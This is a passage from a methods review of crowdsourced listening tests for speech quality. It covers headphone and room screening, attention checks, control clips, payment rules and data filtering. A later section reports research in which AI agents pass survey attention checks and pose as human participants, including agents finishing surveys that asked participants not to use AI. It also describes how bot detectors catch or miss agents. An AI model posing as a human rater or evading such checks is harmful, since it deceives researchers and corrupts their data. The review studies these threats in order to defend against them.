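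The strict result is better evidence than the lenient one, even though its gap is smaller, because its failing group was the larger one. Only about a dozen submissions failed the lenient version, and averages from so few ratings are unreliable. Most of the settings in between showed no clear difference. Naderi and Möller recommend the lenient version because it wastes fewer submissions. However, a person who picks at random among the three answers will pass it about 80% of the time, compared with 11% for the strict version. The lenient version can therefore mainly identify people who honestly say they hear no difference, and it is close to useless against careless ones.

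Raters who failed gave higher scores to clips with background noise than raters who passed did, presumably because noise in their own room masked the noise in the recording. They also gave lower scores to clips that were too quiet. The two groups agreed on clean speech and telephone-bandwidth speech. Bad rooms therefore bias certain scores in a predictable direction, and collecting more ratings from bad rooms will not correct this. This is a serious problem for a company comparing noise-removal software, because its raters would miss leftover noise.

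### Training clips

Just before the real ratings begin, raters score a few practice clips (six in Naderi and Möller's study), mainly to learn the range of quality they will hear. Someone who has heard only excellent voices may give a 2 to a clip with a slight buzz, which leaves little room on the scale for a much worse one. ITU-T recommends giving every rater the same practice clips in random order, taken from the material under test, and discarding the practice scores.

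A five-point opinion scale has no correct answers, so raters cannot fail the practice step by disagreeing. In *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge*, a contest for noise-removal systems, Reddy, Gopal and colleagues (2020) gave raters practice clips but did not screen raters on their answers.

MUSHRA is different because the experimenter knows which version is the original. Lechler and colleagues gave each rater one practice question and counted the answer as correct if the hidden reference got the highest score, the anchor got the lowest and nothing got zero. Raters had three attempts, with feedback after a mistake. There is good reason to stop after a third failure, because the rater has either misunderstood the sliders or cannot hear the difference between a clean recording and a heavily compressed one.

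### One stage or two

An experimenter can give these tests at the start of the rating task or in a separate qualification study. ITU-T's technical report favours a separate study, in which a large group takes the tests and the experimenter invites a random selection of those who pass to do the rating. The report suggests inviting three to five times as many people as the number of listeners needed per clip, so a test with eight ratings per clip would invite 24 to 40. The experimenter pays everyone who does the qualification properly, including those who aren't invited to rate.

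This means only eligible people reach the clips, but the experimenter has to wait for them. Naderi and Cutler found that collection then depended on whether a limited group was online, and that the rating job could get lost among other jobs on Mechanical Turk. The people who came back might also not be a fair sample of those the experimenter had selected.

They moved the qualification into the first rating task instead. A new rater sees it once, the browser stores the result, and later tasks leave the section out. A rater who fails can still finish the first task and get paid, but then sees a message that no more work matches their profile. Afterwards the software checks eligibility again and rejects answers from people who switched browsers or edited the stored result. This change accounts for the four- to fivefold gain in speed. Reddy and colleagues also report a gain of about fivefold,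 but Cutler worked on both projects and they used the same software, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

When screening is built into the first rating job, everyone who fails it produces a wasted submission. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers*, which tested software that disguises voices, instead used a separate screening study on Prolific, with the Huggins test as its headphone check. Of the 188 people who took part, 127 passed, and 102 of those went on to complete 677 rating jobs between them. If the screening had been part of the first job, the 61 who failed would have added 61 useless jobs, or about 9% more. Most experimenters would accept that to avoid a long wait.

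A separate qualification stage still seems better when the test is long or suitable listeners are rare. An experimenter who needs bilingual listeners to rate translated speech will reject most applicants, and paying each of them for a full rating task would be expensive.

### Certificates that expire

A rater's hearing is unlikely to change within an hour, but someone who passes the room test at nine in the morning may be rating next to a television by ten. Repeating the test with every batch would solve this, but its four pairs would add eight clips to the 12 being rated.

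Naderi and Cutler store a temporary certificate in the browser of each rater who passes the room test, so the rater doesn't have to repeat the test until the certificate expires after 30 minutes. This cut raters' overall working time by 40%.

The anonymiser study used a longer interval, screening raters every hour and assuming that they kept their headphones on and stayed somewhere quiet in between. Each rating job took about 97 seconds and raters could do at most eight, so someone who worked straight through would finish in about 13 minutes. The hourly rule therefore mainly affected raters who left and came back later, whose surroundings were most likely to have changed.

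Reddy and colleagues also retested the room every hour. ITU-T's report recommends that the access to the rating job that raters gain by training should ideally lapse within 60 minutes, and after 24 hours at most for speech. None of these groups reports comparing intervals, and Naderi and Möller left the best rate as an open question. A rater who takes off the headphones after five minutes also still holds a valid certificate. Short sessions with a limit on the number of jobs probably help as much as a certificate that expires sooner.

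### How strict to be

Strict listening conditions matter most when the differences are faint. Two speech codecs may differ only in a slight roughness on certain consonants, and a rater with a fan running will score them the same. Strict conditions also matter for noise-removal systems and anything with unusual loudness. Even then, a headphone test may not be essential. Lechler and colleagues relied on raters' own reports of their listening device, and their Prolific scores still came close to the experts'. One likely reason is that raters had to pass a practice question by hearing compression damage on their own equipment, which is the same skill the test required.

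Raters judging whether a voice assistant's reply answers the user's question need to understand the words, and anyone who can pick out digits from noise can do that. Applying the strict room test would mean recruiting about two and a half times as many people, for no obvious benefit. Judgements of emotion or naturalness fall somewhere in between, and there is little direct evidence on them. An experimenter who is unsure can follow Naderi and Möller and run a small pilot in which everyone takes the tests and rates the speech, whatever their results, then check whether those who failed give different scores.

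People hear a smart speaker from across the room, so a company testing the speaker's voice may prefer raters who listen over loudspeakers rather than headphones. Wycisk and colleagues provide an online calculator for choosing a screening procedure, whether the raters should be using headphones or loudspeakers.

The tests also remove people with hearing loss, sometimes by accident. In *Development of an adaptive test of musical scene analysis abilities*, listeners with severe hearing impairment struggled with Huggins pitch, a test meant to detect headphones. Only participants with normal hearing had to pass it. A study that recruits older listeners and applies the usual headphone test to everyone would exclude many of them and wrongly record them as loudspeaker users. If those listeners matter, the experimenter should keep the digits-in-noise score as a description of each rater, and ask about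 headphones instead of testing for them.

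## Designing attention checks and control clips

A rater can pass every hearing, headphone and room test and still stop listening after a few clips, so experimenters hide questions with known answers among the real ones. Attention checks test whether the rater is still listening, and control clips test whether the rater's scores still make sense. Both are easy to add, but poorly designed ones miss most inattentive raters or exclude people who did the work properly.

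### What counts as proof of listening

Online surveys often include a written attention check, such as "Choose 'Poor' for this question". A rater can answer it correctly with the sound off, so in a listening test it shows only that the rater read the question.

The right answer to an attention check has to depend on the audio. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested whether subtitle errors change viewers' opinion of a speaker, and its participants could have followed the talks by reading alone. The researchers therefore asked about the sound after each video. One question was whether there had been a beep, and the other was about background noise. Of 250 participants, 19 failed. Someone watching on mute would naturally answer that they heard nothing, so a question like this works best when the right answer is yes.

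Speech researchers more often use a spoken instruction, as P.808 does. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin and colleagues put a clip that stated the correct answer in a random position. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* used paired tests, with up to 30 real comparisons per session and four checks in which one of the two voices told the listener to pick it. *Crowdsourcing approach for subjective evaluation of echo impairment* (2020) extends the P.808 software to calls with echo. In its checks, the voice names a label when raters use one scale and a number when they use several, presumably because the same number fits every scale.

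If the check is only an announcement, a rater can spot it by playing the first second of each clip and listening for an unfamiliar voice. Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments*, made this harder by starting each check with four seconds of an ordinary test clip. They also prepared 40 versions so that frequent raters would not keep hearing the same one.

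A correct answer to a spoken check shows that the sound was on and the rater understood the words. The rater may still have scored the other clips in the batch at random, and a program that transcribes speech can also follow the instruction.

### Checks on the rater's judgement

A control clip tests the scores themselves. In *Cottage*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of environmental sounds that AI systems had generated from text descriptions. Each batch on Mechanical Turk held ten clips to rate and one control clip in a random position. The researchers listened to every candidate control and kept only those that were clearly good or clearly bad.

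A hidden recording of a real person is the obvious control for synthetic speech and ought to score near 5, but it is becoming less safe as synthetic voices improve. In the second customer-service experiment, listeners heard an actor and a synthetic voice deliver the same reply over a simulated phone line. They chose the synthetic voice as more like a real person in 19% of trials, and as the one they would rather talk to in 36%. For the best-liked system, they preferred to talk to the synthetic voice in 49% of trials. Had these trials been attention checks with the actor as the right answer, honest listeners would often have failed. A badly damaged clip is a safer control because hardly anyone will call it excellent.

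In voice cloning tests, raters score how similar two voices sound. The experimenter can check their attention by playing the same clip twice and failing anyone who scores the similarity below 4, and by playing clips of two different people and failing anyone who scores it above 3. A rater who gives every pair the same score will fail one of these checks.

The matching pair should be the same clip played twice, because listeners don't always recognise two different clips of one speaker as the same voice. *VIPBench* (2026), a large test of how people recognise voices, excluded no listeners or judgements. Some of its pairs were different segments of a single recording, and listeners answered "same speaker" for these only 91% of the time on average. Some of the other answers must have been careless, but others probably reflected honest doubt, and a check built from such pairs would penalise both.

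For side-by-side comparisons, Naderi and Cutler use the undamaged original as both clips. An attentive rater should answer that they sound about the same.

*EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) compared smart-glasses assistants that offer advice while the wearer works. Mechanical Turk workers watched two versions of each video, each with a different assistant talking over it, and chose the more helpful assistant or a tie. One comparison in four was an attention check that paired a real instructor's advice with silence. Of the 100 workers in each comparison of systems, 84 to 89 seem to have passed, judging by the number of answers Kim kept. However, the interface displayed captions, so a worker with the sound off may have been able to see which version contained advice.

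Many interfaces also block ratings until the clip has played. Kim required workers to play at least half of both versions. Each video was centred on the moment the instructor spoke, so a worker who watched only the first half could have missed most of the advice. In the *Cottage* study, workers had to play every clip at least once, and in the 2015 experiment they had to play each one to the end.

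The main benefit of compulsory playback is that raters save little time by cheating. In a batch of ten eight-second clips, a rater who ignores them all still spends 80 seconds on the page, and rating them honestly takes only a little longer. Compulsory playback doesn't show that anyone was wearing the headphones, though.

### Lucky guesses and honest slips

The chance that a random clicker passes a check is the number of accepted answers divided by the number of options. The chance of passing several checks is the product of the separate chances. The table also includes a careful rater who fails one check in 20.

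| Check | Accepted answers | Passes one | Passes two of two | Passes three of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken instruction, five options | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Paired check, no ties allowed | 1 of 2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Paired check, ties allowed | 1 of 3 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Control clip known to be a 5, fails if two or more points off | 2 of 5 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Control clip known to be a 3, same rule | 3 of 5 | 60% | 36% | 22% |
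| Careful rater, any check | | 95% | 90% | 86% |

Control clips of very high or very low quality work best, because those of middling quality are nearly useless. Combining different checks also catches more random clickers. Naderi and Möller put one spoken check and one control clip into each batch of 12 clips. If the control clip is a 5 and the experimenter also accepts a 4, a random clicker passes both checks 8% of the time. In the customer-service study, if listeners had to get all four paired checks right, a random clicker would pass in one session out of 16.

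The number of workers who fail an attention check can understate the number who click at random, because some random clickers pass by chance. Kim's check had three possible answers, including a tie, so a random clicker had a one in three chance of passing. If the 11 to 16 workers who failed were all clicking at random, about five to eight more random clickers would have passed and stayed in the data.

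Adding attention checks rejects more random clickers but also more careful raters. Suppose 10 of 100 submissions come from random clickers and 90 from careful raters, who fail one check in 20. One spoken check rejects 8 of the clickers and 4 or 5 of the careful raters. Three spoken checks, with no mistakes allowed, reject almost all 10 clickers and about 13 careful raters, so more than half of the rejected submissions come from people who did the work properly.

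Allowing one mistake in three checks is much better. A random clicker then passes about 10% of the time, and a careful rater fails less than 1% of the time. Of the same 100 submissions, this rule rejects 9 clickers and about 1 careful rater, so it catches more clickers and rejects fewer careful raters than a single check. The drawback is that everyone spends more time on checks.

### Whether checks change how people work

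Real raters may fail to follow spoken instructions much less than one time in 20. Naderi and Cutler ran the same P.808 test five times, and only eight submissions in total failed the attention check. Each run collected about five ratings for each of 700 clips, so with ten clips per batch the five runs needed at least 1,750 submissions, and fewer than one in 200 failed. Naderi and Cutler explain this partly by the practice section, which had already shown raters a sample check.

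The check therefore did almost nothing as a filter. Naderi and Cutler keep it because raters may work harder when they know someone is checking. The main evidence for this in speech testing is the 2015 experiment by Naderi and colleagues.

The experiment recruited 179 people on Crowdee, a German mobile platform where many workers were students who had taken part in laboratory studies. They rated 200 clips with various kinds of telephone damage, in batches of five, and the researchers compared the results with laboratory scores. The platform assigned each person to one of four groups:

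- No check.
- A recorded message saying that the team wanted people to work attentively, followed by a request to select a particular answer.
- Animal noises inside one clip, with a question about them straight away.
- The same animal noises, with the question at the end of the batch. Anyone who had not been listening would have to replay everything to find the answer.

| Group | Rejected submissions | Spearman correlation with laboratory | Typical difference from laboratory | Conditions that matched the laboratory (of 50) |
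|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 0.886 | 0.426 | 27 |
| Spoken message | 2 | 0.909 | 0.375 | 35 |
| Animal noises, question straight away | 1 | 0.897 | 0.411 | 30 |
| Animal noises, question at the end | 46 | 0.909 | 0.390 | 30 |

A condition "matched" if the 95% confidence intervals of the crowd and laboratory averages overlapped.

Only two of the message group's approximately 960 submissions were discarded, so discarding bad work can't explain its better scores. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the message motivated people by showing them that their work was valued. Deutsche Telekom submitted the same results to ITU-T in *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2017) and recommended that the crowdsourcing standard then in preparation include the use of motivational messages.

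The evidence is weaker than that recommendation implies. According to Deutsche Telekom, the group without checks did not finish all its batches in the time available, so its averages rested on fewer ratings and would be noisier even if the raters were just as careful. The researchers also report that the difference between 35 and 27 matching conditions is statistically significant (p = 0.023), but that p-value was calculated by treating the 27 as exact. A standard test that allows for chance in both groups gives about 0.10.

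A motivating message probably helps a little and takes only a few seconds, so it is worth including. The memory test at the end of the batch is harder to justify. The researchers lost 46 submissions to it, some of them probably from attentive people who forgot an animal, and the scores were no better than with the message.

### What a failure should lead to

Naderi and Cutler's software uses different criteria for paying for a submission and for using its ratings. It accepts a submission for payment if the rater played every clip to the end, passed the test for wearing both earpieces and answered the attention check correctly. It uses the ratings only if the rater also passed the room test, scored the control clip correctly and gave sufficiently varied ratings. A rater in a noisy flat who follows every instruction therefore gets paid, but the experimenter leaves the ratings out.

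The control clip seems to belong in the second group. When Naderi and Cutler calculated system scores only from submissions that passed it, the scores from the five runs correlated at 0.995 on average, compared with 0.824 for submissions that failed it. Part of the gap must come from the smaller number of failed submissions, since averages from fewer ratings are less stable.

An experimenter also has to decide whether a failure counts against one submission or against the rater. Naderi and colleagues removed the submission with the wrong answer but kept the rater's other work. In their MUSHRA test, Lechler and colleagues entirely removed any rater who failed more than 20% of the questions in a block. A rater failed a question by scoring the damaged anchor above the hidden original, or by giving every version except the anchor the same score.

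Their blocks are short, so the rule always allows at least one failure. With four codecs, the original and the anchor, a block holds four questions, and the second failure removes the rater. Someone who moves the sliders at random will put the anchor above the original about half the time and pass a block 31% of the time. A careful rater who makes this mistake on one question in 20 is removed only 1.4% of the time. Lechler and colleagues are stricter, giving raters a second and third block only if their answers also meet the criteria of the practice question.

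A percentage limit on failed attention checks makes sense only when there are enough checks. *TTS-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for proving who owns a speech model, used a small paid panel and excluded anyone who failed more than 10% of them. That limit allows two mistakes with 20 checks but none with four.

The same study excluded listeners whose scores on hidden control clips were more than 1.5 points from the panel's average. Each rule removed 2 of the 24 people recruited. Comparing listeners with the panel means the experimenter doesn't have to establish the right score beforehand, but it assumes that the majority is right. If most of the panel misses a faint hiss, the rule may remove a listener who heard it.

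Rules against identical scores are meant to catch people who click the same button all the way down the page. *LILAC* (2026), which presents a method of compressing speech into very little data, used such a rule in its MUSHRA test. Raters also had to score a muffled anchor below two copies of the original on two separate questions, which random scoring would pass one time in nine. All 40 people who finished the test passed every check. The researchers fixed the rules before collecting any scores, so they could not choose exclusions that favoured their own codec.

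An honest rater may have good reason to give identical scores on a five-point scale. If a batch contains ten excellent voices and the rater has an 80% chance of giving each a 5, all ten get a 5 in about 11% of batches. To avoid rejecting these raters, an experimenter can put one bad control clip in every batch and include its score when checking for variation, since anyone who is listening will mark it down.

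### Raters who stay in the middle

Many careless raters vary their scores, but only slightly. In *Cottage*, Lin and colleagues rejected a submission if its score for the control clip was two or more points from the reference score. Raters who kept all their scores near the middle of the scale mostly passed.

A rater who uses only 2, 3 and 4 can give a 4 to any clip that sounds roughly fine and a 2 to any that sounds broken. These scores are never more than one point off, even when the control clip is a 5 or a 1. The rater needs to listen to each clip for only a moment, and the scores barely separate a good system from an average one.

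The researchers therefore also monitored how often each worker gave a control clip exactly its reference score, which raters who stay near the middle of the scale seldom do. They also tracked the standard deviation of each worker's scores on the real clips, a measure of their spread. The standard deviation is about 0.5 for a rater whose ten scores are 3, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, and about 1.4 for a rater who gives each of the five possible scores to two clips.

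A narrow spread of scores doesn't prove that a rater was lazy, because average quality scores in this study clustered around 3 and an honest rater would also have given plenty of 3s. Lin and colleagues reviewed unusual workers by hand and barred them from later batches only if the review confirmed the problem.

They also kept lists of workers, giving good ones a "trusted" qualification and early notice of new batches and removing access for those with poor records. To become trusted, a worker needed no rejections, accurate scores on control clips and a high correlation with other workers' ratings. The correlation requirement has the same weakness as the panel average in *TTS-Guard*, and over many batches it could fill the pool with people who hear things alike. Agreement would then rise even if the ratings were no more valid.

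### When to withhold payment

Both of Lin's studies rejected a submission after one failed check and gave the task to someone else. Both also required an approval rate above 98%, so a careful worker who failed one check in 20 would have dropped to an approval rate of about 95% and lost access to these tasks and many others. That worker would have had a 64% chance of at least one rejection over 20 batches.

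At the slip rate in Naderi and Cutler's runs, the same chance is below 10%. Rejection is therefore easier to defend when the check is a clear spoken instruction and raters have already heard an example. It is much harder to defend for a control clip, because the experimenter has asked for an opinion. Refusing to pay for an unusual opinion is unfair unless the clip is so extreme that no attentive listener could disagree with the expected rating. The instructions in the *Cottage* study at least told workers that each batch contained a hidden control clip and that failing it could lead to rejection.

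*AudioCALM* (2026), which presents a system that generates speech, sound effects and music, reports paying listeners for every completed session, including those that failed the attention checks. The affected ratings were discarded and replaced with ratings from other listeners, and anyone who passed all three checks received a bonus. This rewarded careful raters without withholding base pay from people who made an honest mistake.

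Paying for failed work adds little to the cost of a study. The *Cottage* study needed about 5,180 accepted submissions at $0.40 each, or roughly $2,070. Paying for another 10% that failed would have added about $210. A stronger objection is that guaranteed payment could attract people who never intend to listen. To limit this, a requester can restrict new raters to one or two batches until they have passed their checks, and bar those who keep failing from further work without taking back what they have earned.

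## Raters who use AI, and automated agents

Researchers designed attention checks and control clips to catch people who stop listening. Language models create two further problems. A human rater may let a chatbot supply some of the answers, or an agent (a language model linked to software that clicks and types on web pages) may complete the whole task. Nearly all the evidence on both problems comes from written surveys, and only some of it applies to listening tests.

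### AI-assisted answers

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. All lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. The survey included multiple-choice questions and written answers, and the page recorded typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if someone admitted it or repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere.

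| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Longer, 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Standard, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Standard, 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Standard, with copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The differences between the Prolific versions could be chance, since 8% is only four people. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, even though both groups met the same approval requirement. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of the participants in the standard version also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. One person or group may have run several of these accounts.

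Disabling copy and paste seems to have reduced AI use, although Xu and Malkin had to estimate it differently in that version. The data were still poor, as 29.4% of submissions contained useless written answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Xu and Malkin therefore advise leaving copy and paste on, though they suspect the restriction would work better on other platforms.

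Another estimate for Prolific is close to theirs. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, researchers compared the keystrokes of 928 participants with the text they submitted and concluded that about 9% had used AI or other outside help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with AI-mediated answers in up to 45% of submissions to the researchers' own studies, though Xu and Malkin treat that figure as an upper bound because it is based partly on copying and pasting.

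All these figures concern written answers, but most listening tests ask for a click on a scale. A bored rater is more likely to click at random than to ask a chatbot for a score, because passing it the clip takes longer than guessing. The Mechanical Turk figure therefore does not mean that AI produced 84% of the listening scores collected there. The risk is greater when raters must also write something, such as the short reasons that Du and colleagues collected for each preferred reply.

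Asking for a written answer might still help to find careless raters. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Chatbots answer that question easily, so Xu and Malkin think these people clicked through the multiple-choice items themselves without paying attention. A rater who pastes in a polished paragraph about a voice may have rated that voice just as carelessly.

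Even a modest share of uninformative ratings shrinks the measured difference between voices. If two voices differ by 0.40 points and 9% of the ratings come from people who score both the same, the measured gap falls to about 0.36. Simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* suggest that undetected cheating at about this rate can shrink effects by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%.

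### Agents and written attention checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent on the OpenAI model o4-mini and gave it 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. The agent passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). Another question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time.

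Much smaller models can pass such checks too. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran agents through a survey with one check on a page of text questions and another on a page of images. Three text-only models with seven or eight billion parameters passed both checks in every completed run. They could not see the images, but descriptive labels in the page's code revealed the answers.

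When the researchers replaced those labels with neutral ones, the text-only models fell towards chance on the image check but still finished the survey. Panda and colleagues also tried three models that can process images. Two never completed a survey, mostly because they failed to choose a valid next step. The third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, completed a moderate share of its runs and nearly always passed the image check, with or without the original labels. Larger models would probably make fewer of these navigation mistakes, so the failures are weak evidence that surveys can keep agents out.

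Some commercial agents refuse to take surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran Gemini, Claude and Perplexity agents through their survey 90 times each. Gemini refused every time, while Claude finished 35 runs and Perplexity 28. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 attempts and Perplexity finished 7. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent reported AI use when asked. Asking raters not to use AI, and asking whether they did, is therefore worthwhile, but Westwood's results show that this will not stop someone who has told an agent to pose as a person.

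### How often agents take part

Agents can pass as participants, but this does not show that many do. The largest count is in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint covering 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The detected responses resembled those of older scripted bots more than those of language models. Differences between human participants on different types of platform affected data quality several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers did.

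Prolific had a stake in that result. It funded the study, employs two of the authors, and owns the main detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the findings because Prolific has not let them test the tool. The study also recruited participants with high approval ratings, so its figures may be too low for studies with looser requirements.

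Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood tested only the easier half of the problem. A person can give an agent a survey link, but to earn money repeatedly on a managed platform, the agent needs an account with a believable history and must avoid the platform's monitoring. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this, and he withheld his code. One coauthor of the reply works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound. Account requirements and monitoring give less protection against an established rater who lets an agent do the work.

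Ordinary human fraud may explain some of the suspicious activity. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people abroad with little English who posed as eligible participants, and Facebook posts selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Raters with little English would do badly in an English listening test, but a spoken attention check has a good chance of catching them.

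### What carries over to listening tests

No published study appears to have tested a browser agent on a crowdsourced listening test. The nearest evidence concerns audio CAPTCHAs, the short listening puzzles that websites use to block bots. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven schemes in use were both vulnerable to AI and difficult for people.

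In *When Being Wrong Is Right*, Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept audio directly. On nine earlier puzzle schemes, the most successful attempts got an accepted answer 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the scheme. Some of the puzzles required transcribing characters read out over noise, which is close to the digits-in-noise hearing test. Experimenters should therefore assume that the hearing test screens people's hearing but does little to stop software.

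Spoken attention checks have the same weakness, and Westwood's agent already handled the speech in survey videos as text. The checks do still catch people who have the sound off, and listening tests such as the one in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* still use them.

Bao and colleagues propose puzzles built on sounds that people reliably mishear. For example, a very short silence splits a noise in two, but listeners hear one noise, so the puzzle accepts "one" and rejects the physically correct "two". Models passed the two puzzles at most 19% and 17% of the time, and passed both at most 3% of the time. People passed them 78% and 90% of the time, and passed both 76% of the time.

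In a listening test, the pair would turn away 24 of every 100 honest raters. The Huggins headphone test rejects 19% of people who are wearing headphones, so running it first would leave only about 62 of the 100, if the two kinds of failure are unrelated. Some of the puzzles also work only if people miss very faint or very low sounds. A rater with sharp hearing and good headphones might hear those sounds and fail, although codec tests need such raters.

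An agent that passes the checks and rates clips from transcripts could judge whether a reply answers the question, but it would have to guess at naturalness because a transcript contains almost nothing about the voice. A model that processes the audio might give more plausible scores, but nobody seems to have measured how closely agents' naturalness ratings match a crowd's.

Comparing a rater's opinions with the expected ones is unlikely to expose an agent. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran agents through ten psychology experiments in a browser, none with sound. The agents showed typical human preferences and biases in 66% of the cases where the data allowed a test, but patterns that reflect good performance in only 31%. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed every completion check. However, the four models were inexpensive, and a stronger model, tried once per experiment,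 got further.

Naturalness has no right answer, so an agent that gives every decent voice a 4 looks like an ordinary rater unless it also gives a 4 to a badly damaged control clip. Several accounts running the same model could also give very similar ratings. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users' written answers resembled each other more than other people's did. If the same is true of ratings, agents would raise agreement between raters while making the scores less valid.

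### Countermeasures and their costs

Prolific offers two "authenticity checks". One looks for signs that a participant took written answers from an AI tool, and the other looks for automated browsers. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared the browser check with other methods, using 125 people from Prolific and 125 runs by five agents. Gordon works for Prolific, which promotes the check.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
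|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA score from Google's bot detector | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Questions that people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Written attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 15% |

When agents are rare, even a good method can flag more honest people than agents. Among 1,000 raters of whom 1% are agents, mouse tracking would catch about 9 of the 10 agents and wrongly flag about 40 people. Prolific's bot check wrongly flagged none of the roughly 125 people tested, but with a sample that small, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.4%, or about 24 people in the same 1,000. An experimenter should treat a flag as a reason to look at the ratings more closely, not as a reason to refuse payment. At its launch in February 2026, Prolific's check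 worked with studies built in Qualtrics, a survey tool, so a laboratory with its own listening interface may not be able to use it.

Logs of mouse movement are easier to add. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), a detector identified every agent from mouse measurements alone. Gordon warns that the thresholds need recalibrating for each survey, and a page with one play button and five options produces little mouse data. Raters on phones have no mouse. Xu and Malkin note that unnecessary logging raises privacy concerns, and they told participants in advance what the page would record. For a listening test, logging playback times and tab switches is less intrusive than logging everything a rater types, and more relevant to whether the person listened.

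Identity checks are meant to confirm that each account belongs to a different person. Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* lists checks for unique internet addresses and unique device fingerprints, which identify a computer even after its user resets the browser. Two housemates who share a connection would fail the address check, and if they also share a laptop they would fail both. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* says that methods based on internet addresses need careful review under EU data protection rules. A platform that already holds verified identities can check for duplicate accounts without passing the details to every laboratory.

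A visual check for bots takes little time. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 Prolific participants found a value hidden in a moving image, in 10.7 seconds on average. For 100 raters at $15 an hour, the check adds less than $5 in pay. But it would exclude blind raters, who can judge speech as well as anyone.

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a baseline study and then limiting the main study to participants who gave good data. This has the same costs and delays as a separate qualification study in a listening test, but the experimenter learns how each rater behaves without collecting more personal data. The protection lasts only while the same person uses the account, so a laboratory that keeps a panel for months should periodically repeat some of the baseline tasks.

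On platforms where agents are still rare, a small listening test can start with the simplest measures: asking raters not to use AI, asking them directly at the end whether they did, and giving the audio files neutral names so that the page's code does not reveal which clip is the control. Fingerprinting and detailed logs are easier to justify after suspicious accounts have appeared in a pilot.

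## What discarding ratings does to the sample and the scores

After collecting ratings, the experimenter decides which ones to discard, a step called filtering. The raters and ratings that remain are the retained sample. Filtering usually brings the scores closer to what attentive listeners think. It also wastes the money spent on the discarded ratings, and a badly chosen rule can change the mix of raters or bias the data toward the expected result.

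### How much is lost

In *SOMOS*, Maniati, Vioni and colleagues (2022) describe the ratings they discarded in unusual detail. They had 987 people on Mechanical Turk rate the naturalness of 20,000 sentences spoken by 200 text-to-speech systems, all trained on one speaker's voice. Each submission contained 22 clips: 20 synthetic ones from different systems, one recording of the speaker herself, and one spoken attention check. The 395,318 ratings therefore came from about 18,000 submissions.

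The researchers read a few submissions by hand and noticed two patterns that suggested careless work: the same score for every clip, and synthetic clips averaging about as high as the real recording. They added two patterns based on the planted clips, a wrong answer to the attention check and a score of 1 or 2 for the real recording. They then counted how often each of the four occurred among raters in the United States, Britain and Canada.

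| Pattern | US | Britain | Canada | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to the attention check | 12.1% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Real recording scored 1 or 2 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Same score for every clip | 2.5% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Synthetic clips averaging above the real recording, or less than about 0.1 below it | 45.5% | 32.0% | 5.7% | 36.4% |
| None of these | 49.0% | 66.2% | 93.5% | 59.8% |

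The columns add up to more than 100% because one submission can show several patterns. The first three patterns together account for at most 20.9% of all submissions. The rules discarded 40.2%, so at least 19.3% of all submissions were discarded because of the fourth pattern alone.

Other studies discarded far less of their data. Kim, who compared smart-glasses assistants, kept 252 to 267 of the 300 judgements in each comparison, or 84% to 89%. In a repeated test of noise-removal software, Naderi and Cutler approved 88.71% of submissions on average. The gap is due more to the rules than to the raters. Kim discarded people for failing one attention check, and if Maniati and colleagues had done the same, they would have kept 92.2% of their submissions.

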